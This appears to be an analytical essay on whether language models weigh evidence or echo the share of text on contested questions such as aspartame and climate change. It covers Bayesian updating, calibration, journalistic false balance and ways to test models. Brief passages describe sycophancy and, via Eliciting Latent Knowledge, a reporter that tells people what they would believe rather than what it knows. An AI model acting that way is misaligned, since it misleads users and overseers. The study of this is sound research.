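# Whether Language Models Weigh Evidence or Average Text on Contested Questions

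## Balanced answers and how a language model produces them

A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People put *contested questions* to these programs, meaning questions on which the public disagrees, whether or not the evidence settles them. The reply is often an *even-handed answer*, one that presents competing views without clearly favouring any of them. To the question whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, a model might reply with something like this (the wording is invented, but the type is common):

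> Research on aspartame and cancer is mixed. Some observational studies report a slightly higher risk among heavy consumers, and a World Health Organization agency classes the sweetener as possibly carcinogenic. Other studies find no link, and food regulators consider it safe at normal intakes. If you are concerned, you may want to limit how much you consume.

At least three processes could have produced that paragraph, and reading it more closely will not show which one did. The model may be *weighing evidence*, which means moving towards a hypothesis in proportion to how much better it predicts the evidence than its rivals do. It may be *averaging text*, which means giving each view prominence in proportion to its *text share*, the fraction of relevant passages that support it. Or the paragraph may come from *trained neutrality*, a balance that later training or instructions produce regardless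 of what the model would otherwise judge.

The aspartame evidence illustrates what such wording can hide. In July 2023, two expert bodies published their findings together in WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) cited "limited evidence" and classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, its Group 2B. A joint WHO and UN food committee, JECFA, kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. These findings mostly don't conflict. IARC's classes grade the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, not the risk at a given exposure, and 2B is the third of four levels, as the trade outlet Food & Drink Business reported. JECFA looked at intake and found the evidence of a link in humans "not convincing", according to a WHO official quoted in Perfumer & Flavorist's *IARC x WHO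 Release Aspartame Hazard and Risk Assessment Results*. A careful answer would explain how the two findings fit together, but even then the model might have picked up the explanation from one good article.

### From training text to an answer

Training begins with a very large body of text, which developers cut into *tokens*, words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher one. Suppose that "Aspartame is" continues with "safe" seven times in ten and with "harmful" three times in ten, and that nothing earlier in the passage gives away which is coming. If the model gives "safe" the probability q, its average penalty is

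−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. There the penalty is 0.61. A model that put 0.95 on "safe", because the evidence pointed that way, would pay 0.93. At this stage, then, the procedure rewards matching the text, including its mistakes.

Real passages contain clues to their source, so a model learns to continue a toxicology review differently from a wellness blog. The main dispute about averaging is whether learning to predict all these kinds of text also produces something that can assess evidence. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) take the skeptical side in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They argue that models usually give the mainstream scientific answer because the mainstream view dominates the internet in technical fields.

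In a common form of *post-training*, the next stage, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters may prefer an answer because it reflects the evidence well or because it avoids offending anyone. Developers also write down how they want the model to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, the company asks for uncertainty that fits the evidence, even when that means contradicting official bodies, and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It also lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default behaviour that *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude, can switch off. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match its aims, and readers cannot tell from the document whether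 calibrated judgment or default balance shaped a given paragraph about aspartame.

A model usually receives more than the user's question. A *system instruction*, text that the operator places ahead of the user's words, may ask for both sides of every controversy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains OpenAI's published framework for how its models should behave. An earlier version, as OpenAI announced it, ranked the company's instructions above developers' and developers' above users', but left most of the guidelines open to override. A tester who sees only the final answer may therefore be seeing the effect of an operator's editorial policy.

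The prompt may also include documents found by *retrieval*, in which a search system adds passages relevant to the question and the model continues from all of that text. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched Google for pages on each side of disputed questions and cut each page down to its most relevant paragraph. They then gave a model one paragraph for Yes and one for No, and told it to use nothing else. A paragraph's *win-rate* was the share of such pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding a line that only stated the topic raised the win-rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it slightly. The models were of the LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 generation, so the numbers may not carry over to current ones. More generally, retrieving one page for each side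 makes the prompt evenly split, however lopsided the literature is. In the paper's leading example, on aspartame, the paragraph for Yes described an observational study with a 13% higher cancer risk, while the paragraph for No relied partly on statements from sweetener and beverage trade associations.

### Word probabilities, stated probabilities and prose

A tester can read a model's position from its token probabilities, its stated probability, or the prose of its answer, and the three often differ. *Token probabilities* describe which word comes next. After "Does aspartame cause cancer? Answer yes or no", for example, the model might assign 0.6 to "No" and 0.3 to "Yes", with the rest spread over other words. Treating these numbers as evidence of the model's view of aspartame requires further assumptions. The *stated probability* is the number the model writes when someone asks for one,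 such as "15%".

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much an answer's token score depends on the text before it. They took answers from five open models on four question sets, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The answers' average token score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, but the models looked underconfident after the bare question in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and overconfident after the other prompt in all 20.

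The order of the answers also changed. On average, a correct answer outscored a wrong one with probability .568 after the bare question and .757 after the longer prompt. The figure for stated confidence was .702. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. These results complicate that finding, because which measure looks better depends partly on where the token probabilities are read. They also complicate experiments that add evidence to a prompt and measure the change in probability. Adding evidence changes the preceding text, so some of the change in probability may have nothing to do with what the evidence says. Wan and colleagues compared their edits with a control in which they added only "Thanks for reading!", and a control of that kind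 seems the minimum for such experiments.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Their internal activity is more informative about their accuracy than the percentages they state.

Prose is harder still to turn into a number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives average numerical meanings for 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". Those averages describe human usage, and a model's "unlikely" may not match it. Many even-handed answers also contain no such expression, only a phrase like "research is mixed", which is compatible with a probability of 5% or 50%.

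### Three kinds of contested question

*Open empirical questions* have a factual answer that the present evidence leaves in doubt, such as whether heavy aspartame use slightly raises the risk of cancer. *Settled questions* have an answer that the evidence makes clear but part of the public rejects, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. *Value questions* depend on what people ought to want or permit, such as whether the state should tax sweetened drinks.

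Weighing evidence requires hypotheses that predict different observations. On an open empirical question, a tester can work out beforehand how much a new trial should move the answer. On a settled question, the evidence strongly favors one side, so an evenly split answer is wrong, and where public text is more divided than the evidence, averaging and weighing should give different answers. These tests don't work on a value question, such as whether a tax is right, because no observation is more likely if the tax is right than if it is wrong. An even split on the tax could come from good judgment, from copying the public debate or from training, and a tester could not tell which. A tester can still separately check the factual parts of a value dispute, such as whether the tax reduces consumption.

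Collections of test questions often mix these kinds. Wan and colleagues' collection includes both "Do compression garments improve athletic performance?" and "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" Some of its conflicts are only about the meaning of words. Whether coral snakes live in Africa, for example, depends on whether the term includes the Old World species. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) instead analyses value-laden items separately and draws its main results from climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, where the right answer is known.

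### Balanced coverage and balanced evidence

Journalism researchers studied this problem long before it arose in language models. Under the norm of balance, reporters are expected to give the legitimate spokespeople of each side in a dispute roughly equal attention. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) tested how this norm affects science coverage. They sampled stories on global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and coded how each one treated the human contribution. Of the 340 relevant stories, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones. Another 35.29% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what scientists were saying. From 1990 on, the gap between newspaper coverage and the scientific consensus was statistically significant every year.

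*False balance* means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, thought that giving views equal weight was a sound check on bias in political and social stories, but he objected to applying the same rule to science.

The 2004 figures no longer describe current newspapers, though they are still widely cited as if they did. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, coded print coverage from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 2,397 (90%) represented the science accurately, 150 (under 6%) showed false balance and 113 denied or played down the human role. The two samples differ in countries and newspapers, and the later one includes letters and editorials, so comparing them is not a clean measure of change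 over time. Still, a model that averaged the older stories would hedge about the cause of warming, while one that averaged the newer articles would come close to the consensus without assessing any climate science. A correct answer on a settled question therefore does little to show that a model weighed the evidence.

In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, the communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody noted that journalists use balance to signal that the truth is somewhere in the story, while audiences conclude that "no one knows what's true". She proposed *weight-of-evidence reporting*, in which journalists present the competing views and add where the bulk of the evidence and expert opinion lies, without having to decide who is right. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of expert agreement even when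 the consensus view appeared beside it. A weight-of-evidence statement afterwards removed the effect. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes a version for public debates in which the host invites more advocates of the consensus than deniers. This version represents the strength of evidence by the number of speakers on each side, which a text-averaging model could reproduce.

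Cheon tested three small open models for false balance by asking them the settled questions, sometimes with a user who voiced strong doubt, and collected 135,000 single replies. Scores for false balance stayed near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 3, though the scale was coarse, and one model's statements of settled fact weakened in longer conversations. The result is evidence against the idea that these models treat every disputed topic neutrally. It doesn't show whether they weigh evidence or average text, because the text on these topics may well lean the same way as the evidence.

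### The arithmetic of an update

To say that an answer moved too little or too much, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule supplies it. Take the hypothesis that a sweetener raises cancer risk, and start at a probability of 0.50, the *prior*. *Odds* are the probability for divided by the probability against, here 0.50/0.50 = 1. Now a study reports an excess of tumours. Suppose that a study of this design would report one with probability 0.60 if the hypothesis is true and 0.15 if it is false. The ratio of the two, 0.60/0.15 = 4, is the *likelihood ratio*, which for two fully specified hypotheses like these is also the *Bayes factor*. The rule is

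posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The new odds are 4 to 1, and the new probability, the *posterior*, is 4/5 = 0.80.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A *deciban* is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a Bayes factor, so a factor of 4 is 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6 decibans. An *update* is the change in log-odds after new evidence, and it can be measured in decibans. A second, independent study of the same strength adds another 6 decibans and raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A press article that only repeats the first study adds roughly zero. Evidence with a factor of 1/4 subtracts about 6 decibans.

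Percentage points would hide this regularity, because the same evidence moves them by different amounts:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior after a factor of 4 | Change in points | Change in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.97 | 7 | 6.0 |

Near 0% and 100%, rounding a model's stated probabilities can make its updates look large in decibans. Going from 50% to 51% is an update of less than 0.2 decibans, but going from 98% to 99% is about 3. A stated 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which no finite evidence can move, so this test doesn't work on the stated numbers of models that nearly always report maximum confidence.

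Two further measures are calculated over many answers. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements are true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.80 are true. Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a statement given 0.80 scores 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false.

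Two perfectly calibrated models can differ in how well they separate true statements from false ones. Given 100 statements, half of them true, one model might assign every statement a probability of 0.50. Another might assign 0.80 to fifty statements, of which forty are true, and 0.20 to the other fifty, of which ten are true. The second model's Brier score is 0.16, better than the first's 0.25, because its probabilities show which statements are more likely to be true.

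## What each explanation predicts

Bayes' rule can be used to define *weighing evidence* exactly. A model weighs evidence if its updates are proportional to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so that 6 decibans of evidence move it twice as far as 3. A model that always moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires still weighs evidence, but too cautiously.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) calls the update the weight of evidence, and calculates it for each experiment as a model reads up to sixteen that bear on one hypothesis. This measures how far the model moved, but a tester still has to work out how far it should have moved given the evidence. A model weighs evidence if its updates are proportional to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so that 6 decibans of evidence move it twice as far as 3. A model that always moves half as far as Bayes' rule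 requires still weighs evidence, but too cautiously.

Under *text averaging*, the probability the model assigns to a view, or the space it gives that view in prose, depends only on the view's text share. In the strict version, the probability or share of space equals the text share. A large trial and a weak survey count equally if they fill the same number of passages.

Under *trained neutrality*, whether the model gives a balanced answer depends on the topic. On subjects marked as controversial, it presents both sides even where its token probabilities strongly favour one.

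The aspartame paragraph has a fourth possible origin, *agreement with the user*, which researchers usually call sycophancy. The answer shifts towards the view the user has stated or seems to hold. This can also produce a balanced answer, because a user who asks in a neutral tone, or who mentions having heard good arguments on both sides, may get both sides back.

The four explanations come apart when a tester changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

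| Explanation | Stronger evidence, same number of reports | More copies of one report | A request for a probability instead of prose | The user states an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing evidence | Moves in proportion to the log of the Bayes factor | Little or no change | Same position in both formats | Little or no change, unless the user adds evidence |
| Text averaging | No change | Moves towards the copied view | Both formats follow the text share | No change, except as the opinion adds text to one side |
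| Trained neutrality | Stays balanced | Stays balanced | A lean may appear that the prose did not show | Stays balanced |
| Agreement with the user | No change | No change | Both formats follow the user | Moves towards the user |

The table describes pure cases, and some of its predictions are less certain than they look. An oncologist's opinion about aspartame is weak evidence, so a model that weighs evidence could reasonably move slightly towards it. A model that only continues text may also seem agreeable, since sceptical questions on web forums tend to attract sceptical replies. Training for neutrality may extend to numbers, so that a model simply answers "50%" when asked for a probability. One model can also give numbers that follow the evidence and prose that stays neutral whatever the numbers are, so it is safer to apply an explanation to a kind of answer than to a model.

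### The argument for averaging

Many people think that the matter needs no experiment, because the way developers build these systems already settles it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train language models to predict text.
2. Prediction rewards matching the frequencies in that text.
3. So a model's answers to contested questions mirror the text shares of the competing views.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, come close to stating the averaging view in full. They describe large models as systems designed to reproduce the actual probabilities of text on average. They infer that the models will be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, and hold that the models have no conception of truth and falsity. *AI as social technology*, a later essay that builds on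 their work, adds that a model may give no signal that a situation is unfamiliar.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made the more sweeping claim that a language model joins up sequences of words according to how they combine in its training text, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Strictly, this claim concerns meaning, not frequencies. It makes no definite prediction for the table above, because a system could lack any grasp of meaning and still shift its answer by the right amount when someone shows it a trial. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum essay, argues that critics have refuted the parrot claim on some readings but not on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the claim clearly.

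The same paper has more direct evidence on what determines a view's share of the training text. Developers collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 Pew survey had found that 67% of the site's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another training collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, excludes every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, so it probably omits much writing from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. A view's share of the text is therefore a poor estimate of the share of people who hold it, and a worse estimate of the share of experts who do. On aspartame, for example, a wellness site with forty pages on sweeteners contributes more passages than a regulator with one long assessment.

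Developers first train models to predict text. Kelsey Piper objects in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that nobody chats with the result of that stage. She asked GPT-2, a model with no later training, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented biography instead of answering. Current chat models answer because developers then rewarded them for following instructions, being accurate and satisfying the user. A reader replied under the column that later training only shifts the predictions, and that the model already had almost all of its information. Both points seem right, but neither establishes that models weigh evidence. Rewards for accuracy push answers towards the evidence, at least as far as the raters know it, while rewards for satisfaction push them towards agreement with the user.

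Training on prediction rewards matching the frequencies of views where nothing earlier in the passage indicates which view is coming. Scientific papers usually do indicate it, because they report data before drawing a conclusion. Suppose that half of the papers on a sweetener conclude that it is harmful and half that it is safe, and that the conclusion fits the data in nine papers out of ten. A model that doesn't use the data and assigns each conclusion a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69. A model that uses the data and assigns 0.9 to the conclusion they support has an average loss of 0.33. Training therefore rewards some ability to judge data. It also rewards predicting a conclusion that doesn't fit the data when something in the text, such as a trade association's name, makes that conclusion likely.

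*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues more generally that a training objective does not determine what the trained system computes. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The essay cites a study by an Anthropic team of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks the position in the line along curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. It is calculating length rather than looking up how often a line break follows a given word. But predicting line breaks is a narrow skill, and showing that anything comparable happens when Claude reads about clinical trials would take separate evidence.

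Even if the rest of the argument were sound, a model's answers would not necessarily match the share of each view in its training text. A chat system chooses its words using a *temperature* setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature τ, the system raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30, the same shares as in its training text. It answers "yes" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 97% of the time at 0.25, and always near zero. *Transcendence* (2024) likens sampling at low temperature to a majority vote among the experts whose choices the model learned from. It proves that the result can outperform every one of them, provided that the model's single most probable choice already does. A model that answers "yes" 97% of the time when its text is split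 70 to 30 is therefore not strictly matching the text, but it may still only be siding with the majority.

Passages may not all count equally either. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements marked with one of two random strings, one used only for statements that agreed with the rest of the data and the other only for statements that did not. In later training, the model learned new statements more readily if they carried the string that had marked the consistent ones. The effect was small but significant, and it was stronger in larger models. However, in a more direct test, the model learned best from statements with a string it had not seen before, which does not fit well with the other results. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) summarises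 earlier work as suggesting that, when training texts contradict each other, what a model learns depends on both how often a claim appears and how trustworthy its source seems. Something similar seems to happen with claims in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models prefer credible sources but that repetition can reverse the preference.

A weaker version of averaging survives. On this view, a model that answers without writing out any reasoning combines many human answers, giving more influence to those that are relevant and that resemble sources that proved accurate in training. The model has not examined the evidence, just as most people who say Fermat's Last Theorem is true have not examined the proof. The combined answer can be more accurate than those of most of the individuals it draws on, but it fails when nearly all of them share the same error. If the model reasons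 in writing first, that reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, though it does not always do so. This position is much harder to refute than strict matching, and I suspect it is closer to what many defenders of averaging have in mind.

### Knowing what not to read

Collins and colleagues would reject even the weaker version as an account of expertise. They argue that scientists need to know what *not* to read. Physicists dismiss fringe papers in their own field with little deliberation, a skill they learn through long face-to-face contact with other specialists. Language models have no such contact, so on this account they lack the skill and depend on mainstream writing being more plentiful than fringe writing.

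To demonstrate the danger, the team built two customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1, one for the fine structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic interactions) and one for gravitational waves. For each they uploaded ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative physics. Two physicists marked the answers to eleven questions, giving each answer a mark out of ten. The unmodified ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, with an average of 7.9. The fringe versions scored almost nothing above 2. One, for example, derived the fine structure constant from the best way of packing spheres.

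The team had, however, instructed the fringe versions to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Their answers therefore reveal little about how the model would have judged the papers without those instructions. One could test that by uploading the same papers without the instructions, preferably among mainstream ones, and seeing how far the answers moved. The demonstration does show that an operator can make a model argue fluently for a fringe position in perhaps two working days, without retraining it, and that the non-physicists on the team could not tell the difference without help.

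Most of the unmodified model's good marks fit either explanation, since mainstream writing and the evidence agree on points such as the existence of gravitational waves. A few questions may help distinguish the two. Physicists have little reason to write about whether the fine structure constant comes from sphere packing or the golden ratio, so enthusiasts may well have written much of the text on those topics. ChatGPT still rejected both ideas, and got marks of 7 to 9 for doing so. This is only a hint that the answers do not follow the share of text on the narrow topic, because nobody counted the passages and general scepticism about number coincidences is also common in the training text.

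A prompt that involved no fringe papers gives Collins and colleagues better support. They told a panel of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a journal article about it. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to identify such a system. An expert would have stopped at once, but the user had asserted the discovery and asked for a write-up, so the models may have failed because they didn't know the physics or because they were agreeing with the user. Asking them directly whether LIGO could detect such a pair would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

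### When counting opinions is weighing evidence

Averaging and weighing can overlap, because the number of people who hold a view is sometimes good evidence for it. In those cases, a careful reasoner ought to take that number into account.

The classic result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies when an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right with probability 0.65, the majority is right with probability 0.72 in a group of three, 0.85 in a group of eleven, and more than 0.99 in a group of 101. If each voter is right with probability only 0.35, the majority in a group of eleven is right with probability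 0.15, and that probability falls further as the group grows.

Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose ten reports address the claim that a sweetener raises the risk of cancer, with seven supporting it and three opposing it. Each report has a 0.65 probability of being right, whether or not the claim is true, and the claim's prior probability is 0.50. Each supporting report has a Bayes factor of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86, which adds about 2.7 decibans, and each opposing report subtracts the same amount.

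If all ten passages are independent, the three against cancel three of the seven in favour and leave four. The odds are (0.65/0.35)⁴ = 11.9 to 1, and the posterior is 0.92. If the seven in favour are copies of one report, there are only four independent reports, one in favour and three against. The odds are then (0.35/0.65)² = 0.29 to 1, and the posterior is 0.22. The evidence now favours the view with fewer passages, although the text share is still 0.70.

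The cases in between show how much depends on where the seven reports came from:

| Independent sources behind the seven | Net evidence in decibans | Posterior | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.4 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | +5.4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 7 | +10.8 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A model that answered 0.70 would be too confident in the upper rows and not confident enough in the lower ones. Its confidence would also not change with the size of the collection. With seventy independent reports against thirty, the text share is still 0.70, but the odds exceed fifty billion to one. (No real collection of a hundred reports is that independent, since researchers share methods and blind spots.) A tester could vary the number of independent reports as well as the number of copies, keeping the split at seven to three. The model's confidence should grow with the number of independent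 reports if it weighs evidence, but stay the same if it strictly averages text.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this kind of reasoning to argue that a layperson facing experts who disagree often should not go by the numbers. Let X be an expert who asserts a hypothesis H, and Y someone who agrees. The Bayes factor of their joint testimony is

[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and not H)].

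The factor on the right measures what Y adds. If Y repeats everything X asserts, the factor is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y repeats X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is 40% whether X is right or wrong. It also remains true however many such followers X has.

*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can sometimes add support even when they are not independent. It holds that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. Some dependent opinions clearly carry information. Suppose a science editor reprints 90% of the correct reports that reach her and 60% of the mistaken ones. Her decision to reprint has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, or 1.8 decibans, compared with 2.7 for a fresh report in the example above. A tester who adds copies of a report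 to a prompt and expects the model's answer not to change must therefore make clear that nobody checked the original before passing it on.

This blurs the line between weighing and the weaker version of averaging. A model that counted sources, gave more influence to the accurate ones and ignored repetition would be weighing evidence, though the evidence would be testimony rather than trial data. That is often the best method available to a person with no training in toxicology. Averaging differs because its answer depends on the amount of text, including text that adds no information.

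### Why ordinary questions cannot separate the explanations

On most questions, the position that appears most often in text also has the strongest evidence. Researchers report their findings, textbooks and encyclopedias summarise the research, and journalists mostly repeat the summaries, as they did in the 90% of climate articles that McAllister and colleagues judged accurate. A model that follows the text on these questions therefore also follows the evidence, though indirectly.

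Suppose a tester asks 200 factual questions, and on 190 of them most of the text supports the answer the evidence favours. A model that always gives the answer that most of the text supports scores 95%. A model that weighs evidence but gets one question in twenty wrong also scores 95%. Only the other ten questions can be used to distinguish the two models, and the total score doesn't show how each model did on them. A test with 2,000 questions of the same kind would have the same problem.

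*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same difficulty in an imaginary setting. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what each plan will lead to and what a camera will show. The developers add a *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

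Two different reporters would score perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan has fooled the person watching, for instance by tampering with the camera, and the training cases include no tampering that people could miss. The training results therefore don't show which reporter the developers have.

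On contested questions, a model could similarly report what the evidence supports or what people would say about it. A topic where the text no longer matches the evidence, perhaps because hundreds of sites copied one press release, corresponds to the tampered camera. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Christiano and colleagues describe what training could produce in a bad case and do not claim to have found it in an existing model. Their predictor also contains the facts about the diamond, whereas a language model may contain no estimate of aspartame's risk beyond what people have written.

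"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also points out that if the people who label the training cases are ever wrong, the human simulator does better than the direct translator because it reproduces their errors. This applies directly to post-training. Raters who believe that the evidence on aspartame is evenly split will mark down an answer that correctly leans one way, so a model that has learned to predict their judgments will score higher than one that has learned to assess the evidence from trials.

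## Choosing questions that can separate the explanations

On most factual questions, the answer that dominates the text is also the one the evidence supports, so a tester has to look for the exceptions. The search goes like this:

1. List candidate questions on which people publicly defend at least two answers.
2. Decide which answer the evidence supports, by a standard that doesn't depend on how much anyone has written.
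3. Estimate the text share of each answer.
4. Keep the questions on which steps 2 and 3 point to different answers, and put those to the model.

A systematic review can serve as the standard in step 2. Reviewers use a published method to search for every study of a question and then grade what they find, so a hundred press articles about one trial don't change their conclusion. The tester can also record the model's answer and wait for an event or measurement to settle the question. A survey of experts is weaker because their opinions may share a source, but it counts each expert equally, however much they publish. Whatever the standard, the tester should choose it before seeing any answers and note how strong the evidence is. If a review only slightly favors one side, a model that slightly favors the other has made only a small error.

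Real exceptions are rare, so even a small error rate in step 3 lets many ordinary questions into the final set. Suppose that 10 of 200 candidates are real exceptions, and that the tester misjudges which view has more text for one question in 20. The tester then keeps about 9.5 of the 10 exceptions and about 9.5 of the 190 ordinary questions. A model that always gives the majority view in its text should score zero on this set, but it will score about 50% and appear to weigh evidence some of the time. If the tester measures the text shares again by a different method and keeps only the questions that pass both times, ordinary questions fall to about 5% of the set, provided that the two methods' errors are independent.

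A wrong answer on a real exception is still ambiguous. The model may have followed the majority of its training text, or that text may not have included the review that settles the question, which is likely when the review is recent. In a separate conversation, the tester can ask the model to describe the review or the main trials, and exclude the questions where it can't. A model that can describe the trials and still gives the popular answer is much better evidence for averaging.

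### Estimating text shares

A tester can search a model's training data if the developers have published it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduces a platform for searching and counting documents, and applies it to ten large collections. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that counts how often a string of words occurs in open collections such as Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Anyone can use it through a web page. String counts are quick, but they ignore context, so a count for "aspartame causes cancer" would include "there is no evidence that aspartame causes cancer".

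The tester therefore has to retrieve whole passages and classify their stance. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases. For a case on lethal injection, their keywords retrieved 206 documents from Dolma, the collection behind the open OLMo models. They then used Llama 3 70B to score each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5 or mark it as unrelated. As a check, the team scored 80 documents by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's. They averaged the scores for each case. A test of text averaging would do better to count the documents on each side, because fifty documents at 1 and fifty at 5 have the same average as a hundred neutral ones.

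The answers of two OLMo models correlated with Dolma's leanings at 0.57 and 0.63. The answers of six of the eight models tested did not correlate significantly with the opinions of surveyed Americans. But most of these cases depend on values, so the result can't count against the view that models weigh evidence.

Keyword searches miss passages that discuss a topic in unexpected words. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, avoided this by sampling documents at random, between about 145,000 and 474,000 from each of six datasets. For each of eight policy issues, they calculated (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. They compared these scores with the positions of the models trained on the data. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset.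 However, each pair rests on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for Pythia-12B ran from −0.09 to 0.93.

Even a correlation near 1 would not establish strict averaging, because a model that turned every 60% majority into a 95% probability could also correlate closely with its text. Testing for strict averaging requires plotting the model's probability for each view against that view's share of the text and checking whether the points lie on the diagonal.

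Classifiers also make more errors on one side than the other. Ceron and colleagues' classifier found 75% of the news articles that people had labelled right-leaning but only 59% of those labelled left-leaning. If a collection had equal numbers of each, those rates alone would make the left-leaning share appear to be 44%. A tester can correct for this by measuring the rates on a hand-labelled sample and dividing each count by its rate.

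*What's In My Big Data?* reports that about half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates. If the developer left them in, they count toward the text share because the model was trained on them, but they add no evidence. It helps to count documents both with and without the copies and keep questions where the majority changes, such as when seven against three becomes one against three.

Removing identical pages leaves reworded copies behind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection, for documents that shared long sequences of words with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matches, 1.64% of the documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came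 from known government or news sites, so a filter based on web addresses would have missed most of them.

The amount of text also affects whether a model knows a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the team found evidence that the relationship was causal. These were trivia questions with one accepted answer, so the text and the evidence agreed.

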